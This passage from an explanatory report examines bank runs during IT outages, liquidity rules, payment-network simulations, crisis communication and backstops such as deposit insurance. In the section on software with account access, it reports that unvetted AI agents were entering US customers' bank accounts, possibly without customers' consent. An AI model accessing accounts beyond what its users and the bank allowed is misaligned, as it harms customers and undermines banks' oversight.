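Firms would have the hardest choice about where to move their money. Duffie and Younger expect money to flow into government money market funds, which held about $2.3 trillion when they wrote in 2019. Those funds are safe, but they have no direct connection to the payment system and would struggle to handle payrolls at short notice. About $1.8 trillion of the $2.8 trillion in wholesale deposits at the twelve institutions Duffie and Younger studied served purposes like payroll and settling trades. A firm that moved that money into a fund would still need a bank to pay its staff. After an outage like November's, which hit the very largest banks, it might choose a mid-sized bank that was still working,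 the reverse of the movement Cipriani and colleagues found for March 2023.

Wholesale lenders might also refuse loans that normally look safe. A lender that holds government bonds as collateral shouldn't worry much about a bank's solvency, but it may need its cash back the next morning. Duffie and Younger think such lenders could avoid any affected bank, whatever the collateral, but only in an extreme event.

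### What builds up while the bank is offline

Depositors usually can't withdraw from a bank that is down. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, note that this weakens the usual incentive to run, because nobody can withdraw before the others. But the outage protects only the parts of the bank that have stopped working. Clients of its other businesses may leave because they don't know how far the damage extends, and rumours about which banks are affected can prompt withdrawals from healthy ones.

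Meanwhile, outgoing payments pile up. Suppose a bank normally sends $2 billion a day and receives $2 billion, and it goes offline for three days. Other banks can still pay it, because the Fed credits incoming payments even if the receiving bank's computers are down. When service returns, the bank has $6 billion in ordinary payments to send, but it has also received the $6 billion it needs to cover them.

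If frightened depositors want to withdraw another $3 billion, the bank has collected nothing to cover it, and requests that would have come in over three days may all arrive in the first hour. If other banks had also stopped sending money during the outage, the bank would have to cover the whole $9 billion from its own resources.

When service returns, every worried depositor learns at about the same time that withdrawing is possible again, and knows that the others have learned it too. But three days also give the bank time to arrange loans and some people time to calm down. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Yandex's record outflow suggests that the wish to leave can outlast an outage, though monthly figures can't show whether customers left in the first hour or the third week.

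A bank may also have trouble reaching its own cash. To raise money from a government bond, a bank has to sell or pledge it and then deliver it electronically. In 1985 the Bank of New York held billions of dollars of bonds that it couldn't deliver. A bank that has lost its connection to the Fed can't easily send even the reserves it keeps there.

### A bank that passes the test

The Liquidity Coverage Ratio, a rule from the Basel Committee of international bank supervisors, requires large banks to hold enough liquid assets to cover the outflows they would face in 30 days of stress, including a run. The rule assumes that some kinds of funding leave faster than others.

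A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of funding and $27 billion of liquid assets. The table compares the 30-day test with a single very bad day. For simplicity, it ignores incoming money, although the real test lets a bank count some of it.

| Funding | Amount | Leaves in the 30-day test | Leaves in one bad day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured deposits | $60 billion | 5%, or $3 billion | 2%, or $1.2 billion |
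| Uninsured deposits | $30 billion | 40%, or $12 billion | 50%, or $15 billion |
| Wholesale funding | $10 billion | 100%, or $10 billion | 100%, or $10 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | $25 billion | $26.2 billion |

The bank passes the test with $2 billion to spare. It also survives the bad day with $0.8 billion remaining, but it would run out of money if depositors withdrew 53% of the uninsured deposits instead of 50%.

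The hypothetical bank survives only if it can use all $27 billion of its liquid assets that day. At the twelve institutions Duffie and Younger studied, reserves at the Fed, which a bank can spend immediately, covered about 25% of wholesale deposits. All liquid assets together covered about 78%. With the same proportions, the hypothetical bank would have about $8.7 billion in reserves and $18.3 billion in securities. The economists assume that a bank gets paid for securities the day after it sells them. Normally the bank could borrow against them the same day, but if the outage prevented that, it would have $8.7 billion to meet $26.2 billion of withdrawals.

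The hypothetical bank's bad day is deliberately harsh. It loses $25 billion at once, or about 63% of its $40 billion in uninsured deposits and wholesale funding. In Duffie and Younger's severe scenario, 30% of wholesale deposits leave on the first day and 75% within 30 business days. Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion in a day, roughly a quarter of its deposits. The hypothetical bank loses about the same share of its total, but nearly all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured.

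Wholesale lenders also can't normally all withdraw on the same day, because their loans mature on different dates. An outage makes a simultaneous withdrawal more plausible, since every loan that matured while the bank was offline would be due when service returned.

Duffie and Younger found that a typical large bank would get through the 30-day test and a moderately bad cyber run comfortably. It would run somewhat short in their severe scenario, but could cover the gap by borrowing against its securities or from the Fed. Banks that specialize in holding securities for clients were more exposed, because their liquid assets covered only about half of their wholesale deposits. The figures date from 2018, and the economists call their assumptions highly conjectural.

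Hanson et al. (2024) propose changing the 30-day test to require banks to lodge enough collateral at the Fed in advance to withstand a run on their uninsured deposits. The hypothetical bank would then have to arrange the loan against its $18.3 billion of securities before it needed the money.

### One large bank stops paying

An outage at one bank can leave others short of cash even if no depositor is frightened. In 2018 banks sent an average of $2.8 trillion a day through Fedwire, and five of them sent close to half of it. Eisenbach and colleagues used that year's payments to calculate what would have happened each day if one of the five had become what they call a "liquidity black hole", receiving money as usual but sending none.

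They counted another bank as impaired if its end-of-day reserves fell well below its recent average. On average, 6% of the other institutions met that test. These were mostly large banks and held 38% of the assets of the banks that hadn't been attacked. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (2022), gives an estimate of 31% of the network. If the stricken bank stayed offline, the total shortfall grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth.

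The damage depends on timing and financial conditions. The impact was about 11% greater on the busiest days of the year, and choosing the worst date for a particular bank added another 38%. An attacker could choose such a date, but a failed patch or faulty model would hit one only by chance. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) estimated that an attack on one of the five largest banks would have had about 50% more impact in February and March 2020, when the pandemic began, than in the rest of that year.

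Other banks might make things worse by holding on to their cash. Money and Banking's *Cyber risk, financial stability and the payments system* explains that this makes sense for each bank individually but can set off a destabilizing cascade. In the simulation, hoarding increased the average impact by only about 1%, but the payments withheld could exceed two and a half times the country's daily GDP.

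The simulation closest to an AI supplier's failure disabled every bank that relied on one technology company. When that company had several large and medium-sized clients, banks with about 60% of all bank assets became impaired.

The economists left depositors out of these calculations. *Cyberattack on a Big 5 bank could hit entire financial system*, from Insurance Business, quotes them as saying that a run by creditors on a bank that couldn't sell its liquid assets "would surely make our results even larger". Their main scenarios also leave out anything that would make the results smaller, such as a bank finding another way to send its payments.

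### When a supplier really did go down

Banks did find other ways to send payments in the one real case that economists have studied closely. Kotidis and Schreft (2023), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, used confidential Federal Reserve data on an attack that lasted several days. A technology supplier discovered intruders and took its computers offline, which cut off more than 50 banks and other institutions from their usual way of sending money through Fedwire. The average client was among the largest tenth of US banks, though none of the giant banks used the supplier.

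The clients switched to slower methods, such as entering payments on a website or phoning them in, usually no more than three per call. Staff needed prior authorization and had to know how to prove their identity. On the first day only 74% of the clients sent any payments, compared with the usual 93%, and the value of their payments was 72% lower than a week earlier.

Kotidis and Schreft then compared these banks with unaffected banks that were paying the same recipients on the same day. By that comparison, the attack cut the number of payments by 33% and their value by 46%. The clients normally sent 0.7% of the money that moved through Fedwire, so the attack disrupted 0.32% of the total. Using the raw fall of 72% instead would raise that share to about 0.5%, which is still small.

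The affected banks kept receiving money while their own payments were delayed, and their reserves rose 16% relative to other banks. Banks waiting for those payments ran short. On the first day, each additional 1% of a bank's usual receipts that came from the supplier's clients was associated with a 0.7% fall in what it received. Small banks with little cash were more likely to borrow from the Fed. Many larger banks borrowed elsewhere, mostly from the Federal Home Loan Banks, and the very largest used their reserves.

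The Fed also kept Fedwire open into the evening, so the banks that were short could send late payments the same day. The fall in their total payments narrowly missed statistical significance, and the disruption seems to have spread little further. In the version published in 2025, Kotidis and Schreft conclude that preparations by banks and the supplier cut the effect on payments by more than half.

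This makes the simulation seem too pessimistic about what banks can do in an emergency, but the attack was also an easier test because it missed the few banks that send most of the money. It also doesn't show how depositors would react. Kotidis and Schreft studied payments between banks and withheld the supplier's name and the dates, so outsiders can't check what depositors had heard. Missing payments were enough to put other banks under pressure, without a rumour or a headline about AI.

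### Software with access to the account

On November 16, 2026, the day Chase's customers couldn't log in, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that AI agents could accelerate runs by moving deposits faster than banks could respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that AI agents that banks hadn't vetted were getting into US customers' accounts, and that JPMorgan, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and others were racing to contain the risk. Shrivastav (2026), in *US Banks Detect Unauthorised AI Agents Inside Customer Accounts*, adds that banks struggle to tell agents from human customers and to know whether a customer agreed to an agent's access. During a run, a bank might not be able to tell whether withdrawals came from nervous customers or from software acting without their knowledge.

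Banks benefit from customers who don't bother to move their money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026) cites a Financial Times figure of about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest at JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* suggests that assistants like Meta's Muse could soon sweep household cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5.0%, while checking accounts pay an average of 0.1%. Apollo, an investment firm, could gain from money leaving banks. Crosman's *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (2026) reports that technical obstacles and customers' inertia make a mass sweep unlikely any time soon.

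A customer who lets an agent move money for better interest has also removed the effort that would normally slow a withdrawal in a scare. Moving money for interest isn't a confidence run, even if the bank loses the same deposits. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* makes a similar point about companies. A person may pause, call the bank or wait for confirmation, while treasury software that responds to risk alerts may send the money immediately. The article describes a hypothetical scenario and notes that AI did not cause Silicon Valley Bank's failure.

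Like human customers, AI agents can't withdraw money while a bank is offline. But an agent can try again every few seconds, so it would probably be among the first to withdraw when service returned. Thousands of agents retrying at once could also slow the recovery.

It is less clear whether agents would make households more likely to run. Many of the people who queued at Toyokawa Shinkin probably didn't know that their money was insured. A well-designed agent would take the insurance into account and might leave the money where it was. Corporate treasurers already move large sums within hours, so agents would save them less time, but agents might remove the phone call in which the bank can explain its position.

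### Two kinds of simulated investor

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, published by the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested how different kinds of AI behave when each has to guess what the others will do. Simulated investors each held shares in a fund and had to decide whether to cash them in or stay. As with a bank, the number who left determined the fund's survival only if its finances were neither very weak nor very strong.

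Some of the investors were Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error which action pays best. All of them cashed in, even when the fund's finances gave them no good reason to. Leaving always brought a small, certain payment, while staying sometimes lost an algorithm everything, and each loss lowered the value it placed on staying. An algorithm that always leaves doesn't find out that staying would have paid. The economists call this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too.

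The other investors were large language models, which reasoned from a written description of the situation. They never cashed in when the fund was strong, but they were unpredictable in the middle range. Identical models with the same instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, and only some cashed in. When the economists gave each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, the models' beliefs became more alike and they all took the same action, as Goldstein and Pauzner's theory suggests. The Q-learning algorithms didn't respond to such information.

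The simulated fund had no deposit insurance and no outage, so the results are only a rough guide to how depositors would behave. Most assistants that might manage household cash are built on language models, which is mildly reassuring for strong banks. An algorithm that had learned from past losses would be more worrying, because it might behave the same way whether or not the bank was sound.

In the simulation, identical language models with the same information still disagreed, which complicates the worry that agents built on the same few models would all do the same thing. Agents reacting to a headline about an outage would also mostly be reading the same news. If they behaved like the simulated investors, a bank with finances in the middle range might lose a few customers after one outage and most of them after another, even if the bank had not changed.

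## What should banks and authorities say, and when?

Worried depositors, and any software acting for them, react to what they hear about an outage, and some of that comes from the bank. In the first hour a bank usually can't say why its systems failed, but it can often tell a customer with rent due what matters more to her: whether her balance is intact, whether she can get the money another way, whether it is insured, and when she will hear more.

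A depositor who can still use a card or a branch has less reason to rush to withdraw money when the app comes back. A fixed time for the next update gives her a reason to wait and makes an hour of silence less alarming. The cause matters mainly to large depositors, who want to know whether the outage could happen again and whether their second bank has the same weakness. A short notice on a phone screen should therefore cover customers' money before the cause.

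### A sentence on a survey screen

The best experimental evidence on calming depositors comes from the weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Sandri, Grigoli and colleagues (2023), in *Keep calm and bank on*, surveyed 6,327 American adults with bank accounts from April 28, 2023. They asked people to rate, on a 10-point scale, how likely they were to withdraw deposits over the next year for fear their bank might fail. Then they showed four groups of about 1,000 people one statement each and asked again. A control group of about 2,000 saw no statement.

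| Message | Effect on willingness to withdraw |
|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank had failed after a sudden run | Up by 0.17 points |
| The FDIC insures individually owned deposits up to $250,000 | Down by a similar amount |
| The Federal Reserve had called the banking system sound and resilient | Down by a similar amount |
| President Biden had said Americans could have confidence in the banks | No clear change on average |

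A change of 0.17 points is small, about a twentieth of the normal spread in people's answers. The economists estimated that learning of the failure would lead households to withdraw 2% to 3% of the deposits at their main bank, an outflow that a bank with ordinary reserves could manage.

Of the two successful messages, the Federal Reserve's statement lowered people's estimate of the chance that their bank would fail, and the insurance message made them less likely to expect losses if it did. On average, respondents put the chance of their own bank failing within a year at 18% and thought they would lose 45% of their deposits if it failed. Multiplying those averages gives an expected loss of about 8% of deposits. Half of the respondents had under $10,000 in the bank, so for most of them the true figure was close to zero. Only one in four knew the insurance limit, so a bank that reminds customers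 of it is correcting a large and common mistake.

The messages mostly failed to reassure the people most likely to leave. Customers who had been with their bank for less than ten years reacted strongly to news of the failure but not to any of the reassurances. People with large deposits became more willing to withdraw after reading the Fed's or Biden's statement, perhaps because they wondered why officials felt the need to make it. The result for large depositors is shaky, because only about 9% of respondents had more than $100,000 in the bank, so each group probably contained fewer than 100 of them. But large depositors caused most of the damage in March 2023, so a general reassurance could do harm if it unsettles even a few of them.

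The survey measured people's intentions minutes after they read a single sentence, and no group read both the bad news and a reassurance. It was also about bank failures, not outages. During an outage, a prominent notice about deposit insurance might make some customers think of bank failure for the first time. A bank can reduce that risk by mentioning the insurance at the end of a notice about the repair and describing it as existing protection.

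### Two bank closures in 1933

Reassurance works better when something has changed to make it true. In February 1933 the governor of Michigan, William Comstock, closed all the state's banks to prevent the failure of one in Detroit. In *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, Silber (2009) argues that the closure set off the panic it was meant to prevent, because it confirmed people's fear that the banks were unsafe. Cash held by the public rose from $5.56 billion in mid-February to $7.25 billion on March 8.

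Governors of other states tried to reassure depositors. Ohio's said on February 17 that there was no occasion for a bank closure, and Indiana's said on February 23 that there would be none. By March 4 every state had restricted its banks in some way, and about half of Indiana's banks were limiting withdrawals to 5% of a deposit. On February 24 Maryland's governor said in the same remarks that the recent withdrawals were unjustified and that the banks should close the next day, which would have made depositors who had already withdrawn their money feel they had been right to do so.

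Franklin Roosevelt became president on March 4, 1933, and closed every bank in the country from March 6. On the evening of Sunday, March 12, he spent fifteen minutes on the radio explaining what the government had done and when banks would reopen. Banks that the Treasury found sound would open on Monday in the twelve Federal Reserve cities, on Tuesday in other cities with clearinghouses, and from Wednesday elsewhere. He told listeners it was "safer to keep your money in a reopened bank than under the mattress". Depositors queued to put their money back, and by the end of the month they had returned $1.18 billion of the $1.78 billion in cash that had left the banks since February 8.

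The inspections can't have been the main reason this worked. Silber quotes critics who said that nobody could have sorted thousands of banks into sound and unsound in a week, and that the government had no clear standard for doing so. He credits the Emergency Banking Act of March 9, which let the Federal Reserve issue new currency against banks' assets. In a telegram the public didn't see, Roosevelt also promised the Reserve Banks that he would ask Congress to cover their losses. In effect the government had guaranteed every deposit in a reopened bank, and the *New York Times* reported that bankers read the law that way. Roosevelt mentioned the new currency in his broadcast, so financiers could check that he had the means to keep his promise. Most listeners probably just heard that the banks were safe.

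Other economists give the closure much less credit and date the recovery from Roosevelt's later commitment to raising prices. Silber answers that the Dow Jones index rose 15.34% on March 15, the first day of trading after the closure. The rise is barely statistically significant once he allows for the days without trading, and it reflects everything investors had learned in nearly two weeks. The return of cash is stronger evidence because it began on the first morning. Some of the cash may have come back for other reasons, since the Treasury had also told banks to refuse withdrawals meant for hoarding.

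In March 1933, every US bank closed at once, and depositors who had lost access to their money for a week or more still brought cash back when the banks reopened. A closure therefore need not ruin confidence. In earlier runs, however, banks that closed alone and later reopened lost far more deposits than those that stayed open. The 1933 closure didn't mark out any one bank as weak, and a bank with an outage doesn't have that protection. It can still follow the rest of the 1933 approach by checking its records before it reopens, telling customers that it has done so, and saying which services will return first.

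### What Chase told its customers

Chase was right to mention customers' money in its first statement on November 16, 2026, which said they still had access to their funds. A Chase spokesperson also blamed a bug and ruled out a cyberattack, according to Xinhua's *Service outages reported at major U.S. banks* (2026). Chase expected to finish its repairs by the end of the day, Veiga (2026) reported in *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*, and its systems were recovering that evening.

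Access to funds was the one part of Chase's statement that any customer could test, and many found the claim false. *JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage* (Mack, Casiano and Curto, 2026) described customers who had trouble withdrawing funds, and *Bay Area Chase customers hit by banking disruptions* (Kveglis, 2026) reported problems at cash machines and branches around Tampa Bay. On the day of the statement, a photographer also photographed a woman in Irving, Texas, who couldn't get a Chase drive-up cash machine to work. A customer who has caught the bank in one error has less reason to believe the rest of the statement, including the claims about an attack, which she can't check.

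Chase probably meant that customers' money was still there. It should have said so, admitted that some people couldn't log in or use a cash machine, and listed what still worked.

### Naming AI early or waiting

Banks and authorities have reason to speak early, because somebody else will offer an explanation if they don't. On the evening of the Chase outage, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that he believed "the SI" (super intelligence, the administration's term for AI) was responsible. *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Mullin's source was a contact in the technology industry whom he wouldn't name. A bank that knows its own AI tool made the change that broke its service gains little by hiding this, because the story will probably come out, as Amazon's did. An early explanation can also calm fears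 about the bank's finances.

Banks and authorities have reason to wait before naming a cause. Early attributions are often guesses, and they are hard to take back because some suspicion remains when people only half believe the correction. People also generalize from one algorithm's failure to another's, so a bank that wrongly blames AI may cause trouble for other banks as well as itself.

Both arguments allow a bank to describe the event without naming a cause. For example, it can say "We installed an update at 9:02 and have removed it", which engineers can establish within hours. "AI caused the outage" is an interpretation that people may dispute for months. Chase came close to this approach. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) quotes the bank's spokesman, Joe Evangelisti, blaming "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system".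 According to Lichtenberg, an FBI official traced the fault to software that Chase had released that Monday.

Two days later, news broke that banks had told Congress about rushed patches for flaws that AI had found. Both accounts can be true if the software released on Monday was one of those patches, but Chase hadn't said what the software was for. Someone who heard "a bug" on Monday and "AI" on Wednesday could reasonably have thought the story had changed. If the release was a security patch, Chase could have said so on the first day with little harm to itself.

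When AI did contribute to the failure, the bank should say how. "An AI tool wrote the update", "we were fixing a flaw that an AI had found" and "criminals used AI to attack us" have very different implications for other banks. The bank should also say whether it knows of others using the same system, because treasurers elsewhere will want to know.

### Denying a rumour or ignoring it

A denial also spreads the rumour to people who had not heard it. Only 35% of the people Sandri and colleagues surveyed knew that SVB was a bank, and the message about its failure had no effect on them. It affected the others about twice as strongly as the sample as a whole. Suppose 50,000 of a bank's million customers have seen a post claiming that it has run out of cash. If the bank emails all its customers to deny the claim, the other 950,000 will hear it for the first time.

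Saying nothing is also risky, because staff without instructions will improvise, as they did at Toyokawa Shinkin, where their notice seemed to confirm the rumour.

FGS Global, a consultancy that sells communications advice, recommends giving staff talking points for different audiences, from retail customers to finance chiefs, and speaking more broadly only in some situations. The advice is worth taking despite its source, because branch and telephone staff can answer people who have heard the rumour without spreading it to others. The bank can also tell all its customers what is true ("branches have cash and are open until six") without mentioning the rumour. A public denial makes sense when most customers have already heard the rumour or a big news outlet has reported it.

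The denial then has to remain true through the following week. The governors of Ohio and Indiana would have done better to say nothing about closures they couldn't prevent.

### One voice or many

Roosevelt's bank closure replaced a patchwork of state rules with one policy and one explanation. The federal response in November 2026 was closer to the patchwork. In a single interview, Mullin suggested that AI was the cause, said he was 98% certain there was no cyberattack, and called the incidents "all individually unrelated". Edwards quotes Mullin in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* comparing software that repairs itself to a change order on a house, where one alteration leads to others. The comparison could also describe many faults that have nothing to do with AI.

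Francis (2026) reported in *Trump Goon Mocked for His Bizarre Pep Talk on Outage Chaos* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged Americans to see the outages as a kind of vaccine. The comparison was a poor choice for a nervous public, since people take vaccines to protect themselves against something worse.

But a single speaker has drawbacks too. In the survey, Biden's statement reassured only Democrats who hadn't already heard it, while the Fed's reassured respondents on average across the sample. Roosevelt had a new law to point to, whereas the survey gave respondents only one sentence from Biden. Skeptics may also discount anything a bank says about itself. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Lichtenberg he doubted that the companies were being fully candid or that anyone had finished investigating.

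Statements from several institutions can help if each covers only what it knows firsthand. On November 16 a U.S. Bank spokesman said the bank's systems weren't directly affected but that Zelle payments to or from other banks might be late. The company that runs Zelle said its network was fully operational and that a problem at some banks might be delaying payments. Evangelisti said the trouble had affected other banks only in their transactions with Chase. The three accounts were consistent, and they were more convincing than if Chase had vouched for everyone.

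The bank should speak about its systems and balances, the FDIC about insurance, and the Federal Reserve about cash and payments between banks. They should agree on the basic facts and the time of the next update before anyone appears on television. Officials without direct knowledge of the cause should refer questions to the people who have it.

### "Not a cyberattack"

Customers fear an attack more than a fault, so a bank has good reason to say quickly that it was not attacked. But intruders can go unnoticed for days, and if the bank has to withdraw that statement, it will have misled customers about what frightened them most.

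| Who | How they put it | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chase | "It is not cyber-related" | Any later evidence of an attack |
| FAA, on its own outage | No indication of a cyberattack; root cause still under investigation | Evidence of an attack that it already had |
| Microsoft, on its own outage | "No indication" of malicious activity or of action by AI agents | Evidence of an attack that it already had |
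| Markwayne Mullin | "98% certainty" that no attack was under way | Hard to say, since 98% allows for an exception |

The FAA's wording is the safest when the cause is unknown, because a later discovery wouldn't make it false, though it sounds evasive to some people. Mullin's percentage is worse because it is just as uncertain and also draws attention to the other 2%.

Chase's flat denial was defensible if its engineers had already traced the failure to that morning's release. A bank should give evidence like this with a denial, so that people can judge how strong the denial is. Even then, the November polls suggest that a denial may not reach or convince many people, which is another reason to tell them first what state their money is in.

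### Three statements

These sample statements are for an invented bank whose app, website and transfers fail one Monday morning. The bank should delete any sentence that isn't yet true. If it hasn't checked the balances, it should say that it is checking them and will report the result in the next update.

**In the first hour**

> Our app, website and transfers stopped working at 9:10 this morning. We have checked our records, and your balance is intact. Your card still works in shops and at cash machines, and our branches are open. We don't know the cause yet. We will refund any late fee we charge you because of this. As always, the FDIC insures your deposits here up to $250,000 for each type of account ownership. Our next update will be at 11:00, here and on our phone line, even if we have nothing new to report.

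Firms with large balances also need a phone call from someone who can send an urgent payroll by hand. A statement about the $250,000 deposit insurance limit won't reassure a company with $5 million in its account.

**At the end of the first day**

> Our app, website and transfers have been working again since 2:15 p.m. We sent all delayed payments by 6:00 p.m. We compared every account with a separate copy of our records and found no missing money. The trouble began just after we installed a software update, which we have removed. We believe the update was the cause, but we are still checking. We have found no sign of an intruder, and an outside firm is examining our systems. We wrote the update ourselves, and no other bank uses it. If a payment is still missing, you can call us or visit a branch. We will report again at noon tomorrow.

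If an AI tool had written part of the update, the bank would say so here and add that one of its engineers had approved it. Leaving this out would make the bank's next statement much harder to write.

In this example, the bank learns on Thursday that it blamed the wrong thing. A correction has to give a new explanation, because customers who learn only that the first was wrong will go back to guessing. It should admit the mistake in the opening lines, explain how the bank made it, repeat whatever has not changed, and go to everyone who received the original.

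> On Monday we told you that a software update had probably caused our outage. We were wrong. An AI tool that helps run our servers shut some of them down by mistake. We removed the update and restarted the servers at the same time, so when service returned we thought the update had been to blame. The tool can no longer shut down servers. Other banks use it too, and we have told its supplier and our regulator what happened. Your balance was correct throughout, and all delayed payments have gone out. The outside firm has found no sign of an intruder. We will publish a full account by the end of the month.

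## Which backstops work when the systems themselves are down?

The invented bank in those sample statements could tell customers that their cards still worked and that it had checked every account against a separate copy of its records only because it had arranged for both before the outage. A backstop is a standing arrangement that pays or lends when a bank can't. The two best known, deposit insurance and central bank lending, are meant for banks that run short of money and help less when the problem is a computer failure. Operational backstops, which keep payments and records going by another route, do more for customers in the first few days.

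### Insurance against a different event

A deposit insurer pays only when a bank fails. Under EU law, an authority must first find that the bank can't repay its depositors "for reasons which are directly related to its financial circumstances", or there must be a court ruling. A customer who can't reach her money for two weeks because of an outage at a sound bank has no claim.

When a bank fails, insured money comes back quickly. In the United States it usually arrives on the next business day, as a new account at another bank or as a check, according to a version of the FDIC's *Deposit Insurance FAQs* archived in 2017. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/804* (2026) gives national insurers seven working days from the authority's finding. If a claim needs checking, such as one for an unusually large balance from a house sale, the insurer has up to 20 working days after it receives the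 documents. In *If your bank fails*, the UK's deposit insurer, the FSCS, promises most customers their money within seven days. Its limit has been £120,000 per person and bank since December 1, 2025, according to the FSCS's *Deposit protection limit increase*.

These payouts depend on bank records and payment systems that an outage can disable. The FSCS pays automatically using the failed bank's own data, so those records have to survive. For payouts above €10,000, EU law makes a bank transfer the default, so a depositor needs an account at a working bank. If a fault took down many banks, an insurer could have the money ready but no way to send it. American payouts can go by mailed check, but someone still has to be able to cash the check.

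Deposit insurance works mainly by taking away most households' reason to run, before anyone claims. The treasurer with $4.75 million above the limit still has a reason to run. Governments could insure her too, but Krogstrup and colleagues warn that wider insurance could be expensive for taxpayers if nobody funds it in advance, and that it weakens banks' incentives to be prudent. A treasurer who could lose money has a reason to read her bank's accounts, which encourages the bank to be careful.

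In 2023, depositors left Silicon Valley Bank long after it had made its losses, and dozens of other weak banks had no run. So the scrutiny from depositors that wider insurance would remove may not be worth much, but it would be hard to restore. Congress raised the US limit from $100,000 to $250,000 in 2008 as a temporary measure and made the increase permanent in 2010, according to Brookings' *How does deposit insurance work*.

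A narrower option is to give extra cover to balances that are large for a known reason. The new EU law does this for money from events such as home sales and some insurance payouts. It covers at least €500,000 for six months beyond the ordinary €100,000, and up to €2.5 million for home sales and purchases. Similar cover for payroll accounts would protect many of the firms most likely to run, without insuring every large idle balance. But even a fully insured company can't pay wages from a bank that is offline, so its treasurer might still open a second account at another bank.

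### A loan the bank can't send

A central bank acting as lender of last resort lends against collateral to a solvent bank that is short of cash. It credits the loan to the bank's account at the central bank, and the bank uses the money to pay whoever is asking for it. An outage can block the loan by preventing the bank from delivering its collateral, and it can also prevent the bank from sending the payments.

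Lodging collateral in advance deals with the first problem, because central bank staff can value the bank's loans and check the paperwork before an emergency. Loans are a bank's biggest asset and the hardest to value in a hurry. The hypothetical bank with $90 million of debts has $10 million in cash, $15 million in bonds and $75 million in loans. Suppose the central bank will lend 95% of the value of bonds and 60% of the value of loans. If the bank has lodged only its bonds, it can borrow $14.25 million, which brings its cash to about $24 million. If it has lodged its loans too, it can borrow another $45 million and could then repay more than three-quarters of its debts.

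A bank that can't use borrowed money during an outage mainly needs it when service returns, because its depositors can't withdraw while it is offline. It can use the outage to arrange the loan. An exception is a bank that has to settle every night, as the Bank of New York did in 1985. During the outage, a central bank may do more good by lending to the banks that are waiting for payments from the broken one, because their systems work and they can use the money immediately. If the payment system run by the central bank fails, the central bank can still approve loans, but nobody can spend the money.

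Fast lending may also keep an insolvent bank open. Krogstrup and colleagues add that easier access to such loans could expose central banks to losses, encourage banks to take risks and disrupt lending between banks. Collateral protects the central bank but not the depositors who stay. Suppose a fifth of the hypothetical bank's loans turn out to be worthless, leaving it with $85 million of assets against $90 million of debts. If it closed at once and sold everything at a fair price, each creditor would get about 94 cents on the dollar. Suppose instead that depositors with $50 million leave first, and the bank pays them with its $10 million of cash and a $40 million central bank loan. The central bank gets its $40 million back out of the remaining $75 million of assets, which leaves $35 million for depositors who are owed $40 million, or about 88 cents on the dollar. If those depositors are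 insured, the insurer bears the loss.

Refusing to lend is also risky, because a sound bank might fail and its missed payments would strain others. A central bank can limit the damage by lending for one night at a time while supervisors examine the bank's accounts. Those accounts can help them judge whether the bank is sound, since balance sheets predicted American bank failures fairly well even before 1934. But a bank that can't reconcile its records during an outage can't supply current figures, so the first loan would have to be based on last week's.

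### Closing on purpose

A bank can stop a run by suspending withdrawals, and in Diamond's example a believable promise to suspend them keeps a run from starting. Suspension doesn't require working systems, and an outage that takes a bank offline suspends withdrawals unintentionally.

Suspending payments at one bank can start withdrawals at others. A depositor who hears that another bank has stopped paying may wonder whether hers is next. Taking out a week's money takes her half an hour, while being caught without it could leave her unable to pay the rent. If many people reason this way, their withdrawals lead to the suspension they expected. Michigan's bank closure seems to have had this effect in 1933.

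Greece in 2015 may be a more recent example. *Keep calm and carry cash* (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025), a study published by the European Central Bank (ECB), reports that demand for banknotes in Greece reached a record of nearly €5 billion in June 2015. On June 18 alone, after eurozone finance ministers failed to agree on releasing more funds, it exceeded €300 million. At the end of the month, the government closed the banks and limited cash machine withdrawals. Greeks had other reasons to want euro notes, including fear that their country would leave the euro, so nobody can say how much of the rush came from expecting the closure.

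Suspension therefore makes most sense when one authority closes every bank at once and sets a reopening date, as Roosevelt did. A daily withdrawal limit is gentler. A limit of $1,000 would barely affect most households, but a company with a weekly payroll of $400,000 couldn't pay its staff. The authority would have to exempt payrolls, and a nervous treasurer could then send a large sum to another bank and call it payroll. Someone would have to check those payments, probably by hand.

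### Buying groceries while the bank is offline

When a customer uses a card in a shop, the terminal sends a request through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card, which approves or refuses it. If the bank doesn't respond, the network can use stand-in processing, which means it approves or refuses the purchase itself using limits the bank set beforehand, and sends the bank a list of purchases when it is back online. This suits an outage at a single bank, but the shop's connection and the card network must still be working.

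The bank takes a risk because the network approves purchases without seeing the customer's current balance. The loss is probably modest. If a bank's customers use a tenth of its two million cards on a given day and spend $80 on each, their purchases total $16 million. If the bank fails to recover 1% of that, it loses $160,000 for the day. Setting lower limits would reduce the loss, but more purchases would be declined, and a declined card is one of the things that make customers worry about a bank.

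Stand-in processing fails when a shop can't reach the network. Sweden, where few people use cash, has prepared for that case. Since July 1, 2026, customers have been able to pay by card for food, medicine and, at staffed petrol stations, fuel during data outages of up to seven days, according to *Offline card payments* (2026) from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. The Riksbank agreed on the system with banks, card companies and retailers in October 2025.

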